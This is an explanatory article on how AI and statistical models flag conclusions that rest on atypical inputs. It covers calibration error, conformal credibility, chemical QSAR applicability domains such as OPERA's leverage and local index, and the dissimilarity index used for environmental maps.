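# Flagging AI findings that rely on atypical data

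## What an atypical-input flag says and how it differs from a confidence score

AI systems that sort or interpret data usually give each conclusion a confidence score, which is the system's own estimate of the probability that the conclusion is right. For example, a system might report 95% confidence that a photograph shows a ship. Some systems also add an atypical-input flag when a conclusion rests on data with few or no close counterparts among the examples they learned from. A flagged conclusion may well be correct. The flag means that its confidence score may be unreliable, because a system has little basis for estimating its own error rate on data that were rare or missing in its training.

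An analyst who monitors harbours with such a system might receive two findings in one morning, a new pier at the northern harbour and another at the southern harbour, each with 95% confidence. The northern images are clear overhead views, like thousands in the training data. The southern images were taken through thick cloud and from a low angle, and nothing in the training data looked like them. The confidence scores give the analyst no reason to treat the two findings differently, but a flag on the southern finding would be a reason to order another image before acting on it.

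The US Air Force ran into this problem in 2021 with an experimental program for recognising missiles. It did well on data from one sensor but badly when the sensor angle changed. Its real success rate was then closer to 25%, according to the Defense One article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Military Times later quoted Major General Daniel Simpson as saying, "It was confidently wrong." These round figures come from an official's remarks about one test, but controlled experiments have since produced the same pattern.

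### The terms

A model's training distribution is the range of examples it learned from and how often each kind appeared. For a program that reads handwritten postcodes, it consists of digits in common and less common handwriting, in whatever proportions the collectors gathered them.

An atypical input has few or no close counterparts in the training data. Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, stress that atypical inputs include rare members of known groups as well as inputs from outside those groups. The term "out-of-distribution" is narrower and covers only inputs from a different source or of a different kind than the training data. Gammerman and Vovk, in *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning*, give two examples that show the difference. For a model that reads digits, a digit in unusual handwriting is atypical but still has a right answer, whereas a letter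 is out-of-distribution, and any answer the model can give is wrong.

An atypicality score measures how far an input lies from the training data. Xiong, Deng and colleagues (2023) describe a simple way to compute one in *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks*. They take the network's internal description of an input (a long list of numbers), find the ten most similar inputs in a reference collection and average the distances to them. A large average means the input is isolated. Most flagging systems raise a flag when the atypicality score passes a threshold. A flag on a typical input is a false alarm.

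A finding is a conclusion that a system or an analyst reports, often from several inputs. It relies on an input if removing that input would change the finding or noticeably weaken it. Suppose a report of a southern pier draws on twelve images, one of them cloudy. The finding relies on the cloudy image if removing it lowers confidence from 95% to 60%, but not if confidence falls only to 94%.

### Calibration, and what an average can hide

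In a classifier, a model that assigns one label from a fixed list, the confidence score is normally the probability that the model gives to its top label. The score is useful only so far as it matches the facts. A model is calibrated when 80% of the outputs with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. Engineers check this on examples whose true labels they know, by grouping outputs with similar confidence and comparing each group's stated confidence with its accuracy. Here are invented figures for 1,000 outputs:

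| Stated confidence | Outputs | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 116 | 58% | 2 points |
| 80% | 300 | 231 | 77% | 3 points |
| 95% | 500 | 460 | 92% | 3 points |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps and weights each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (outputs in group ÷ all outputs) × |accuracy − stated confidence|

For the table this gives 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.8 points, or 0.028, which is a respectable result. But Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that the measure's value depends on how one draws the groups, and that it becomes unstable on small test sets. This instability matters for rare inputs because their test sets are nearly always small.

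Suppose that 450 of the 500 outputs in the bottom row came from typical inputs and 50 from atypical ones, and that the model got 435 of the typical inputs right but only 25 of the atypical ones. Accuracy is then about 97% for typical inputs and 50% for atypical ones, although the stated confidence is 95% for both. The row as a whole still shows a gap of only three points between stated confidence and accuracy, because so few of the inputs are atypical. An analyst who holds one of those 50 outputs would see a confidence of 95% for a finding that is as likely to be wrong as right.

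Errors in confidence can also cancel out across inputs. Xiong and colleagues describe a model that gives 70% confidence to everything. Half of its inputs lie in crowded regions of the data, where it is right 90% of the time, and half in sparse regions, where it is right 50% of the time. Average accuracy is 70%, so the calibration error is zero, yet the stated confidence is off by 20 points for every input. Grouping the outputs by isolation as well as by confidence gives an error of 0.2. An extreme case of the same weakness is a model that ignores its input and always reports the overall success rate. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Accuracy* that such a model passes the calibration test but gives no information about which outputs are wrong.

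In 2023, Xiong and colleagues tested 504 publicly available image classifiers for this pattern. For each model, they compared accuracy on the most isolated fifth of the images with accuracy on the least isolated fifth, after matching the two sets for confidence, so a calibrated model should have scored about equally on both. Over 80% of the models showed a statistically significant difference, or 72% after correction for multiple tests, and accuracy was usually lower on the isolated images. Part of the cause seems to be memorisation, which makes a model confident about unusual training images without making it accurate on new ones. Accuracy on isolated images fell by about 32 points between training and new data, compared with 0.6 points for images in crowded regions.

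Recalibration, which adjusts confidence scores after training to match observed accuracy, did little to fix this. The standard method is temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's internal scores by one constant before turning them into probabilities. This raises or lowers confidence on every input together, so it cannot correct overconfidence on isolated inputs and underconfidence on common ones at the same time.

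More recent models have the same problem. Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 image models on four sets of satellite and aerial photographs. On clean images, average accuracy was 0.84 and calibration error was 0.03 to 0.04. They then added five grades of artificial cloud. At the heaviest grade, average accuracy fell to 0.15, and the calibration error of individual models rose to between 0.32 and 0.82, nearly always because confidence stayed too high. A model can't be expected to identify a landscape under full cloud, but its confidence should fall with its accuracy. Temperature scaling fitted on 400 clean images did not fix this, and a more elaborate probabilistic classifier halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. The models' calibration rankings on clean images were almost unrelated to their rankings under cloud.

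The clouds were synthetic, but Roschewitz and colleagues studied natural changes, such as a new hospital scanner or a different way of staining tissue, with 420 models on eight tasks, and their results are more hopeful. Models that started from large pretrained networks were better calibrated throughout, and adding a few unrelated images to the recalibration data improved calibration on the changed data. But improving calibration on changed data often worsened it on ordinary data, so a developer who can tune only one set of confidence scores has to choose which kind of data to favor.

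### Why a classifier can be confident far from its training data

An ordinary classifier has no way to answer "none of these". *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, a 2025 survey, describes the traditional set-up as one in which every test input must go into one of the trained classes, and *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) calls the underlying premise the closed-set assumption: all the labels that matter are already in the data. The arithmetic enforces it. The network computes a raw score for each label, and a function called softmax turns the scores into shares of 100%:

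share of label k = e^(score of k) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all labels

A digit reader that receives the letter B must divide all its confidence among the digits 0 to 9, and if the B looks somewhat like an 8, most of it may go to 8. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) argues that this kind of resemblance causes overconfidence because training on known classes includes nothing to keep confidence low when an unknown class shares their features.

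Having to divide 100% among the digits explains only part of the problem, because the reader could give each digit 10%. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) explains another part. Many networks consist of units that pass positive values on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and applies a linear function in each. A straight line leading away from the training data eventually enters a last region and never leaves it. From there on the scores change at constant rates, so the leading label's advantage over the others grows without limit. With two labels, a lead of 1 in the raw score gives a confidence of 73%, and a lead of 10 gives more than 99.99%. Temperature scaling cannot prevent this, because it only divides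 the scores by a constant, and the lead still grows without limit.

Hein and colleagues contrast these networks with an older type, the radial basis function network, whose scores depend on the distance to stored training examples and approach zero far away from them. All labels then get nearly equal shares of the confidence. The shares must add up to 100%, but a model can divide them evenly, so high confidence far from the training data is a property of particular designs.

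*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) argues that this picture is misleading for deep networks in practice. The theorem's distant inputs are scaled-up copies of ordinary ones, such as a handwritten digit with its pixel brightness multiplied many times over, and real images do not look like that. Deep networks also filter their input for features relevant to the task, so an unfamiliar image need not produce strong scores. Hein and colleagues concede that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have fixed limits.

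In one experiment, a network trained to sort small photographs into ten classes of animals and vehicles had an average confidence of 94.9% on test photographs of those classes, 80.0% on photographs of house numbers and 82.5% on random noise. Confidence was lower on the unfamiliar images but still far above 10%, the level it would have if the network treated all ten classes as equally likely. A confidence threshold low enough to accept 95% of the test photographs of the ten classes also accepted 78% of the house numbers. Later work has tried to improve training, and one common approach adds stand-ins for unfamiliar inputs to the training data and penalises confidence on them. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) argues that developers usually pick these stand-ins by rules of thumb, which miss the regions where overconfidence is most likely.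 Separate detectors of unfamiliar inputs can also fail.

### Two numbers instead of one

One early formal approach was to report unfamiliarity as a separate number. *Transduction with Confidence and Credibility* (Saunders, Gammerman and Vovk, 1999) proposed giving every prediction both a "confidence" and a "credibility". The method belongs to what is now called conformal prediction, a family of techniques that judge a new case by how well it conforms to past ones.

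The method tries out every candidate label in turn. It attaches the label to the new input, puts the pair in with the training examples and computes for each member of the enlarged collection how strange it looks beside the rest. Any sensible measure of strangeness will do, for instance the distance to the nearest example with the same label. The p-value of the candidate label is the share of the collection that is at least as strange as the new pair:

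p-value = number of examples at least as strange as the new one ÷ number of all examples, the new one included

A high p-value for a label means that the input would be an unremarkable example of that label. The method predicts the label with the largest p-value. Confidence is one minus the second-largest p-value, and credibility is the largest p-value.

Suppose there are 99 training examples and one new input, which could be labelled A or B. With label A, two training examples are at least as strange as the new input. Counting the input itself, that makes three out of 100, so the p-value is 0.03. With label B, the new input is the strangest of all, so the p-value is 0.01. The method predicts A with a confidence of 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 and a credibility of 0.03. If the p-values had been 0.60 and 0.01, the confidence would still have been 0.99, but the credibility would have been 0.60. Confidence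 depends only on how badly the rejected label fits, while credibility measures how well the chosen label fits.

Here, "confidence" means the strength of the case against the other labels, whereas an ordinary classifier's confidence score estimates the chance that the top label is right. In the example, the evidence that excludes B at the 5% level also excludes A. In *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, Shafer and Vovk (2007) recommend reporting credibility to avoid overconfidence when an object is unusual, and they count it among the novelties of the theory. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) still defines confidence and credibility in the same way.

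Saunders and colleagues tried the method on handwritten digits from the US Postal Service. They trained it on 500 examples to tell the digit 8 from all others and tested it on 100 more. It misread three, all of them eights, with confidence of 95%, 96% and 99% and credibility of 4.6%, 4.5% and 0.8%. A rule that rejected every prediction with credibility below 5% would have caught all three. The paper lists no credibility values for the 97 digits that the method read correctly, so it is unknown how many of those the rule would also have rejected. Gammerman and Vovk later gave an example from a task with all ten digits, in which their program read a 6 as a 4 with 98.93% confidence and 1.43% credibility. They advise trusting a prediction when confidence is close to 100% and credibility is at least 5% or so.

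If new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, a flag at 5% credibility will needlessly reject no more than 5% of them in the long run. This is because the true label's p-value is 5% or less for at most 5% of such inputs, and credibility, which is the largest of the p-values, can never be lower than the true label's p-value.

No matching guarantee exists for catching unusual inputs. Whether an input counts as atypical depends partly on how the designer chooses to measure strangeness, as an example from Shafer and Vovk shows. They predict the species of an iris from its sepal length, using 24 other flowers for comparison, and the new flower has the longest sepal. When strangeness is the distance to the nearest flowers of each species, the credibility is 32%. When it is the distance to the species average, the credibility is 8%. When it depends only on whether the flower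 is on the correct side of a dividing line, the credibility is 100%, because a very long sepal is safely on the correct side. Confidence hardly changes, at 92%, 96% and 92%, and the prediction is correct each time.

Conformal guarantees are also averages. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023), computer scientist Aaron Roth pointed out that a method can be right for 95% of people while failing everyone in a group that makes up less than 5% of the population. The guarantee no longer holds when new data stop resembling the old, and low credibility is a useful sign that this may have happened.

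### Design choices

Designers of atypical-input flags differ mainly on three points.

An atypical-input flag can be shown as a yes/no mark or a graded score. Credibility is graded, and the 5% rule turns it into a mark. A mark is easy to act on, but it separates inputs with credibilities of 4.9% and 5.1% while grouping 5.1% with 100%. A graded score keeps these differences, but readers must work out what 0.03 means and how much it should worry them.

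A system can flag either the atypical input or the finding that relies on it. For a program that labels single images, the choice makes no difference because each finding depends on one input. But a finding that draws on hundreds of documents or images will almost always include some atypical ones, and flagging them individually doesn't show the reader whether they affect the finding. To flag the finding itself, the system has to test whether it relies on the atypical inputs by repeating the analysis without them. It should remove them together as well as one at a time, because a conclusion supported by two atypical images may stay the same when either is removed but change when both are.

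Designers must also decide whether to show the flag beside the confidence score or merge the two. Xiong and colleagues merge them by correcting the confidence score for how isolated the input is, giving the reader a single, more accurate number. The correction has to come from examples with known answers, which exist for rare cases of known kinds but not for wholly new ones. A merged number also doesn't show why confidence is low. The reader should look more closely at an ambiguous but familiar image, whereas the model may not apply at all to an unfamiliar one. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore sort predictions by both confidence and atypicality.

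Some ways of combining the two scores can even remove the warning. *Enhancing Deployment-Time Predictive Model Robustness for Code Analysis and Optimization* (2025) presents Prom, a system that monitors models that analyse computer programs. Prom computes credibility and its own version of confidence separately, then flags an input only if both are low. Under that rule, an input with low credibility and high confidence, like the misread digits of 1999, would not be flagged.

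## Chemical safety predictions marked inside or outside a model's domain

Users of chemical safety predictions have for years seen a confidence figure alongside a flag for atypical inputs. Tens of thousands of chemicals need screening, and most have no measured properties, because laboratory tests are slow and expensive and often use animals. Regulators therefore also use quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) models, which estimate a chemical's properties from its molecular structure. These models rely on the assumption that molecules with similar structures behave similarly, so the training data provide little support for a prediction about a molecule unlike any they contain.

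OPERA is a free collection of such models. *OPERA models for predicting physicochemical properties and environmental fate endpoints* (Mansouri, Grulke and colleagues, 2018) describes the original 13, which predict properties such as boiling point, solubility in water and how fast a substance breaks down. Their training sets ranged from 112 to 10,537 chemicals. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) applied the models to more than 750,000 chemicals and published the predictions on a website, the CompTox Chemistry Dashboard. Current versions also predict several kinds of toxicity, according to the model list in NIEHS's *OPERA* repository.

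One of the 13 properties is logP, which measures how much more readily a chemical dissolves in oil than in water. A logP of 3 means that the chemical's concentration in octanol, an oily alcohol, is 1,000 times its concentration in water. Regulators want to know this because chemicals with a high logP tend to build up in body fat. Mansouri and colleagues picked out 280 chemicals whose logP an older program, KOWWIN, had overestimated. KOWWIN's typical error on them was 2.79 units, a factor of about 600, and OPERA's was 1.19 units, a factor of about 15. The comparison favours OPERA because the chemicals were chosen for KOWWIN's errors. Large errors on so few chemicals hardly affect an average over 10,000. Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the 280 may lie outside the range of KOWWIN's training data. Users could not easily check this because KOWWIN's developers never fully documented that range.

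### The OECD principle

In 2004, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on five principles for QSARs that regulators might use. A model should have a clearly defined property to predict, an unambiguous algorithm, a defined applicability domain, suitable measures of performance and, if possible, an explanation in terms of chemical or biological mechanisms. The applicability domain is the range of structures and predicted values within which the model achieves a given reliability.

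The principle requires developers to define a domain but leaves the method to them. They also measure the model's accuracy inside that domain, and the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) points out that accuracy is generally higher in a narrower domain. "Inside the domain" can therefore mean quite different things for two models of the same property.

The framework, a guide for regulators, adds four principles for judging single predictions, because even a valid model can produce unacceptable ones. The input must be correct, the substance must lie within the domain, the prediction must be reliable, and the result must suit the regulatory purpose. If a substance is clearly outside the domain, the regulator should normally disregard the prediction. An exception is possible if, for example, nobody can test the substance for technical reasons and the regulator still needs a number. For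 substances near the boundary, the decision depends on the separate assessment of reliability, which covers factors including the model's accuracy on similar substances. That assessment can also make a prediction for a substance formally outside the domain more credible, if chemists have measured similar substances since the model was built and the model predicts them well.

A regulator's finding may also combine several predictions, such as one for each ingredient of a product. Under the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework*, regulators consider how much the finding depends on each prediction. An uncertain prediction for a minor impurity may matter little if the property is solubility. But a single impurity that causes mutations can make the whole substance hazardous, so for that property an uncertain prediction for even a trace ingredient can decide the finding. The framework's second edition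 adds a standard form for reporting such combined results.

### What an OPERA report contains

*The CompTox Chemistry Dashboard*, a 2017 paper about the EPA's website, reproduces OPERA's report on the logP of bisphenol A, a chemical used to make plastics. A green box marked "Inside" shows that bisphenol A is within the model's global applicability domain. Another box gives the local applicability domain index and the confidence level, both between 0 and 1. The report also lists up to five of the most similar training chemicals, with the measured and predicted logP of each.

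OPERA decides between "Inside" and "Outside" by calculating a quantity called leverage. It describes every molecule by a short list of numbers, or descriptors. If x is the list for the new molecule and X is the table of descriptors for all training chemicals, then

leverage = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

A molecule's leverage grows with its distance from the centre of the training data, relative to how widely the data spread in each direction. The mark is "Outside" if leverage exceeds 3p/n, where p is the number of descriptors and n the number of training chemicals. This cut-off is three times the average leverage of the training chemicals. The logP model has nine descriptors and 10,537 training chemicals, so its cut-off is 3 × 9 ÷ 10,537, or about 0.0026.

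Distance from the centre is a crude guide, because the training data may have gaps. For example, a model might have a single descriptor and 100 training chemicals, half with the value −1 and half with +1. The leverage formula then reduces to x² ÷ 100, and the cut-off is 0.03. A new molecule with the value 0 has a leverage of zero, the lowest possible, and counts as inside, although every training chemical is a distance of 1 away. A molecule with the value 1.8 has a leverage of 0.032 and counts as outside, although half the training chemicals are only 0.8 away.

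OPERA's local index addresses this weakness. It measures how similar the molecule is to its five nearest training chemicals, using a weighted distance between their descriptors. A value near 1 means they are very similar.

OPERA bases the confidence level on how well the model predicts the same five neighbours. It predicts each neighbour's property as if the measured value were unknown, compares the result with the measurement, and gives the closest neighbours the most weight. The confidence level is not a probability, so a level of 0.8 does not mean that the prediction has an 80% chance of being right.

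Mansouri and colleagues give rules for reading the domain mark and the local index together:

| Domain mark | Local index | How to read the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Outside | Below 0.4 | May be unreliable |
| Outside | 0.4 to 0.6 | Average reliability: at the edge of the training data, but with fairly similar neighbours |
| Outside | Above 0.6 | Can be trusted |
| Inside | 0.4 to 0.6 | Treat with caution: the molecule falls in a gap in the data |
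| Inside | Above 0.6 | Reliable |

The rules don't cover molecules that are inside the box with an index below 0.4, though these presumably call for even more caution than those with an index of 0.5. The rules also give the local index more weight than the coloured box. A user who relied on the box alone would discard some usable predictions and accept some that fall in gaps. A regulator who follows the OECD's advice to disregard predictions outside the domain therefore has to decide whether "the domain" means OPERA's box or the box and the index together.

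### Reading a report whose marks disagree

In an invented example, a molecule has a predicted logP of 3.1. Its leverage is 0.0011, so the box is green and reads "Inside". The confidence level is 0.85 because the model's predictions for the five neighbours are all within 0.3 of the measured values, but the local index is only 0.45.

By the rules above, the molecule falls in a gap, even though two of its three marks look good. Its nearest neighbours are not very near, so the model's success with them is weak evidence about this molecule. The reader should next check whether the five neighbours in the report share the parts of the molecule that matter for logP. If the new molecule has an acidic group that none of them has, the confidence level of 0.85 applies to a different sort of chemical. An overall similarity figure can miss this difference because, according to the OECD framework, a fragment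 may be very important for one property and irrelevant to another. If the decision depends on the logP, someone should measure it.

The opposite can also happen. Suppose that another molecule is inside the domain, with a local index of 0.85 and a confidence level of 0.30. Its neighbours are very similar to it, but the model's predictions of their logP differ from the measured values by one unit or more, which is at least a factor of ten. No measure of distance would flag this molecule, because the training data contain many similar ones.

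These readings depend on the user seeing all the marks. In 2018 the dashboard showed the domain and accuracy figures only on the page for a single chemical. Users who downloaded predictions for a long list got only the predicted values. As a result, people screening thousands of chemicals at a time, who were the most likely to meet unusual ones, got no warning about them.

OPERA's output has changed since then. A presentation by Mansouri (2023) lists an "accuracy index" from 0 to 1 and a confidence interval, which is a range meant to contain the true value. Unlike the index, the range can be checked for calibration. Brown, Sangion and colleagues (2025) did this in *Quantifying uncertainty in predicted chemical partition ratios required for chemical assessments* for logP and two related properties, using chemicals that were in none of the training sets. OPERA's 95% ranges had to be at least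 four times as wide to contain 90% of the measured values. The ranges of EPI Suite, the package that includes KOWWIN, had to be twice as wide, and those of IFSQSAR, the group's own program, contained 90% without widening.

The size of OPERA's shortfall is uncertain. OPERA's database already holds nearly all public logP measurements, so only eight chemicals were left for an independent test. The researchers added two collections of new compounds whose logP other groups had inferred from laboratory separation times, a less direct method. One of the collections consists largely of big, complex molecules that easily take on an electric charge. Some of the mismatch may therefore come from the measurements. Still, an atypical-input flag should help with this kind of molecule, and OPERA's ranges were much too narrow for them.

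### Which measures find the wrong predictions

A domain mark helps catch errors only if predictions outside the domain are wrong more often. Klingspohn, Mathea and colleagues (2017), in *Efficiency of different measures for defining the applicability domain of classification models*, tested this by comparing two kinds of measure. Novelty measures score atypicality without using the classifier. Confidence measures, such as the ordinary confidence score, come from the trained classifier.

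The researchers used ten public data sets of 186 to 7,747 molecules. The labels included whether a drug enters the brain or harms the liver, and whether a substance causes mutations in bacteria. They trained six types of classifier, including random forests (large collections of decision trees that vote on the answer), small neural networks and support vector machines. They split each data set into five parts and used each part once to test a model trained on the other four.

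For each measure, they then ranked the test molecules from the surest "yes" through the doubtful cases to the surest "no". They scored each ranking by the chance that a randomly chosen true "yes" ranked above a randomly chosen true "no". A novelty measure never beat a confidence measure, although there were a few ties. The gap between the best and worst measures was most often 0.09.

In the bacterial mutation data, for example, putting a random forest's predictions for each label in random order gave a score of 0.80, and a ranking that placed every error in the doubtful middle would have scored 0.96. Ranking by the forest's own probability scored 0.87, while the best novelty measure scored 0.81, hardly better than random order. When the researchers sorted predictions by the forest's probability, fewer than 10% of the most confident 30% were wrong, and error rates above 30% occurred mostly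 among the least confident fifth. When they sorted by novelty, the error rate rose only slightly or not at all as novelty increased.

Klingspohn and colleagues explain the result using the decision boundary, where a classifier switches from one label to the other. Most errors occur near this boundary, where molecules with different labels look alike. An isolated molecule may be close to the boundary or far from it on the correct side, like the iris with the very long sepal whose species was clear. Distance to the training data cannot distinguish these cases because it ignores the labels. Distances also become less informative when each molecule is described by hundreds of numbers, as it was here.

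The classifiers did poorly on the liver data, and neither kind of measure helped much. When a model has learned little about a property, its confidence is also unreliable.

Two features of the study limit what it can show about flags. First, the researchers split nine of the ten data sets at random, so the test molecules came from the same mixture as the training molecules and few can have been very different from them. Second, their score depends only on the order of the predictions. A classifier that reported 99% wherever it should have reported 80%, and 90% wherever it should have reported 60%, would get the same score as one that reported the correct probabilities.

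### Whether confidence holds up outside the domain

A later study, *Explicit Applicability Domain Calculations Can Help Determine When Uncertainty Estimates Are Less Reliable* (Hosni, Gillet and Marchese Robinson, 2026), examined calibration. It tested whether predictions get worse outside the domain and whether the reported uncertainty stops matching the actual errors. Two of the researchers were at the University of Sheffield and the third was at Syngenta, the agricultural chemicals company that funded the work.

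Their domain test needs nothing but molecular structures. It records which small structural fragments each molecule contains and measures distance by how few fragments two molecules share. For a new molecule it takes the average distance d to the three nearest training molecules. It does the same for every training molecule, which gives a typical value and a spread, and then calculates

z = (d − average for training molecules) ÷ standard deviation for training molecules

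The molecule is outside the model's domain if its z is about 1.64 or more, because values that large would occur at most 5% of the time under a normal distribution. If the training molecules had an average distance of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the cut-off would be a distance of about 0.56.

All the models were random forests. For those that predict a number, the researchers used conformal regression, a version of conformal prediction that gives a range instead of a single value. The method sets aside a quarter of the training data and measures the model's error on each of these molecules, relative to how much the trees in the forest disagree about it. It then finds a relative error large enough to cover the desired share of these molecules, here 68%, and scales it by the trees' disagreement about a new molecule to set that molecule's range. The study repeated this 20 times and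 took the median limits. If new molecules resemble the old ones, about 68% of measured values should fall within their ranges.

For models that predict a label, such as toxic or not toxic, they used a method called Venn-ABERS. It also sets aside some data and fits a curve that turns the model's raw score into a probability, on the assumption that a higher score never means a lower chance of toxicity. It fits the curve once with the new molecule counted as non-toxic and once with it counted as toxic. This gives a lower probability p₀ and an upper one p₁, which it combines:

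p = p₁ ÷ (1 − p₀ + p₁)

With p₀ = 0.70 and p₁ = 0.80, the result is 0.80 ÷ 1.10, or 73%. A wide gap between p₀ and p₁ would show that the data provide little information about the molecule.

Hosni and colleagues focused on test molecules that differed from the training data as new chemicals do in practice, rather than on random splits. In most data sets, the test molecules were newer than the training molecules. In the 21 public data sets with numerical values, the researchers grouped similar molecules into clusters and kept whole clusters out of training. The table gives the share of test molecules outside the domain, then the share of data sets or time periods in which the uncertainty estimates were worse outside than inside, and finally the share in which that difference was also statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The ranges in the last two columns run from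 the least to the most favourable way of measuring.

| Data | Test molecules outside | Estimates worse outside | Worse and significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 drug-research data sets, labels | 57–96% | 25–92% | 0–50% |
| 12 toxicity data sets, labels | 2–4% | 67–100% | 0% |
| 21 drug-research data sets, numbers | 0–90% | 60–95% | 0–20% |
| Syngenta, persistence in soil, labels | 15–39% | 75–100% | 0% |
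| Syngenta, logP, numbers | 15–39% | 50–100% | 0–100% |

Most of the differences are in the expected direction, but many are too small or uncertain to prove much. In the toxicity data, only 4 to 20 molecules per test set were outside the domain, too few for a firm result. By one measure, the estimates were worse outside the domain for only three of 12 drug-research targets (25%, the lowest figure in the table). The researchers think the results in the opposite direction were due to chance.

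The difference is clearest in Syngenta's logP data. Inside the domain, the ranges contained at least the intended 68% of measured values in two of four time periods and came very close in a third. The method gave the harder-to-predict molecules outside the domain significantly wider ranges in all four periods, but never wide enough to reach 68%. In the 21 public data sets with numerical values, average coverage was slightly below 68% even inside the domain, and coverage was lower outside than inside in about three quarters of the sets.

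### Ranking errors and trusting probabilities

Klingspohn and colleagues found that distance from the training data is a poor way to pick out wrong predictions, and Hosni and colleagues found that it often shows where confidence becomes misleading. Both can be true of the same model. Here are invented figures for 1,000 predictions:

| Domain | Stated confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy |
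|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside | 95% | 400 | 380 | 95% |
| Inside | 60% | 400 | 240 | 60% |
| Outside | 95% | 150 | 120 | 80% |
| Outside | 60% | 50 | 25 | 50% |

Suppose the developer can send 200 predictions to a laboratory for checking and wants to catch as many errors as possible. Choosing at random would catch about 47 errors, choosing the 200 predictions outside the domain would catch 55, and choosing 200 of the predictions with 60% confidence would catch about 82. The flag is nearly useless for this purpose, as in Klingspohn's results.

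The flag matters much more to a user who has a single prediction with 95% confidence, because the risk of error is 5% inside the domain but 20% outside it. However, the flag doesn't show how large the risk is.

The two studies also used different kinds of test data, which may matter as much as their difference in purpose. In the labelled drug-research data, Hosni and colleagues' test put 5–11% of randomly chosen molecules outside the domain, compared with 57–96% of newer ones. Among the newer molecules, predictions were usually less accurate outside the domain, and for Syngenta's logP data they were less accurate by every measure in every period. A flag might therefore be better at finding errors on new chemistry than it was in Klingspohn and colleagues' random splits. Neither study settles this, because Klingspohn and colleagues did not measure calibration, and Hosni and colleagues did not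 compare distance with confidence as a way of ranking errors.

Hosni and colleagues also cite earlier work in which recalibrating on more recently tested compounds restored some or all of the lost coverage. Recalibration requires new laboratory results, whereas the domain test can run as soon as a chemist has drawn the molecule.

What to do with a flagged prediction depends on how serious a mistake would be. Hosni and colleagues suggest basing decisions only on predictions inside the domain, or treating every prediction outside it as having the greatest possible uncertainty. Either policy is easy to apply when 3% of the molecules are outside. On the newer drug-research molecules, either would set aside more than half of the predictions in every test set, and nearly all of them in some. Hosni and colleagues tested only whether molecules were inside or outside the domain, not a graded score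 like OPERA's local index.

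## Environmental maps that mark where the model lacks comparable data

Researchers cannot sample the soil or count the plants in every square kilometre of a continent, so they take measurements at a limited number of sites. They then train a model to predict those measurements from variables that are available everywhere, such as temperature, rainfall and satellite readings of the land surface. The model predicts a value for each cell of a grid, even for high mountains when all the sites were in lowlands, and those values look no different from the others on the finished map. Scientists who make environmental maps have tested both a yes-or-no mark and a graded score to flag such values.

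*Predicting into unknown space?* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2021) proposed a way to mark map cells where the model lacked comparable training data. The remaining cells form the "area of applicability", a relative of the chemists' applicability domain. Because the model had comparable training data for these cells, its estimated error should hold there on average. Researchers estimate that error by cross-validation, in which they divide the sites into groups, or folds, hold back one fold at a time, train the model on the rest and measure its error on the held-back fold.

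### The dissimilarity index

The method first puts all the predictors on a common scale by subtracting each one's average over the training sites and dividing by its standard deviation. It then multiplies each predictor by its importance, for example how much the model's error grows when someone shuffles that predictor's values. A variable that the model hardly uses then has little effect on distances. For each map cell, the method finds the training site with the most similar weighted predictors, which may be thousands of kilometres away, and calculates

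dissimilarity index = distance to the nearest training site ÷ average distance between all pairs of training sites

An index of 0 means that some training site has the same predictor values as the cell. An index above 1 means that the cell's distance to its nearest training site is greater than the average distance between training sites.

The threshold comes from the training sites. The method calculates an index for each site from its distance to the nearest site in a different fold, because the model had to predict across that distance during cross-validation. The threshold is the largest index that remains after removing outliers, defined as values more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the third quartile. If outliers were kept, one very unusual site could enlarge the area for the whole map.

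In an invented example, a model predicts soil carbon from temperature, which has an importance of 2, and yearly rainfall, which has an importance of 1.5. Its four training sites cover every combination of 5 or 15 °C and 600 or 1,000 mm. The averages are 10 °C and 800 mm, and the standard deviations are 5 °C and 200 mm. After scaling and weighting, two sites are 3 apart if they differ only in rainfall, 4 apart if they differ only in temperature, and 5 apart if they differ in both. The average distance is 4. If the researchers hold back one site at a time, each site's nearest neighbour is 3 away, so every training index is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75, and the threshold is also 0.75.

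| Cell | Temperature | Rainfall | Distance to nearest site | Dissimilarity index | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 °C | 900 mm | 0.85 | 0.21 | Inside |
| B | 25 °C | 1,400 mm | 5.00 | 1.25 | Outside |

The site with 15 °C and 1,000 mm is the nearest to both cells. Cell A is 1 °C cooler, or 0.2 standard deviations, which becomes 0.4 after weighting. It is also 100 mm drier, or 0.5 standard deviations, which becomes 0.75 after weighting. Cell A's distance from the site is therefore √(0.4² + 0.75²) = 0.85.

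The index measures distance to the nearest training site rather than to the centre of the data, so it also rises in gaps between sites, which OPERA's leverage does not detect.

### How the threshold depends on cross-validation

Now suppose that the two cold sites are in one country and the two warm ones in another, and that the researchers hold back one country at a time. Each site's nearest neighbour in the other fold is 4 away, so the threshold rises to 1. A cell with 24 °C and 1,000 mm has an index of 0.9 and moves from outside to inside, although neither the model nor the cell has changed. The map maker can therefore include a larger area by holding back whole countries, but the estimated error will usually rise too, because predicting for a new country is harder.

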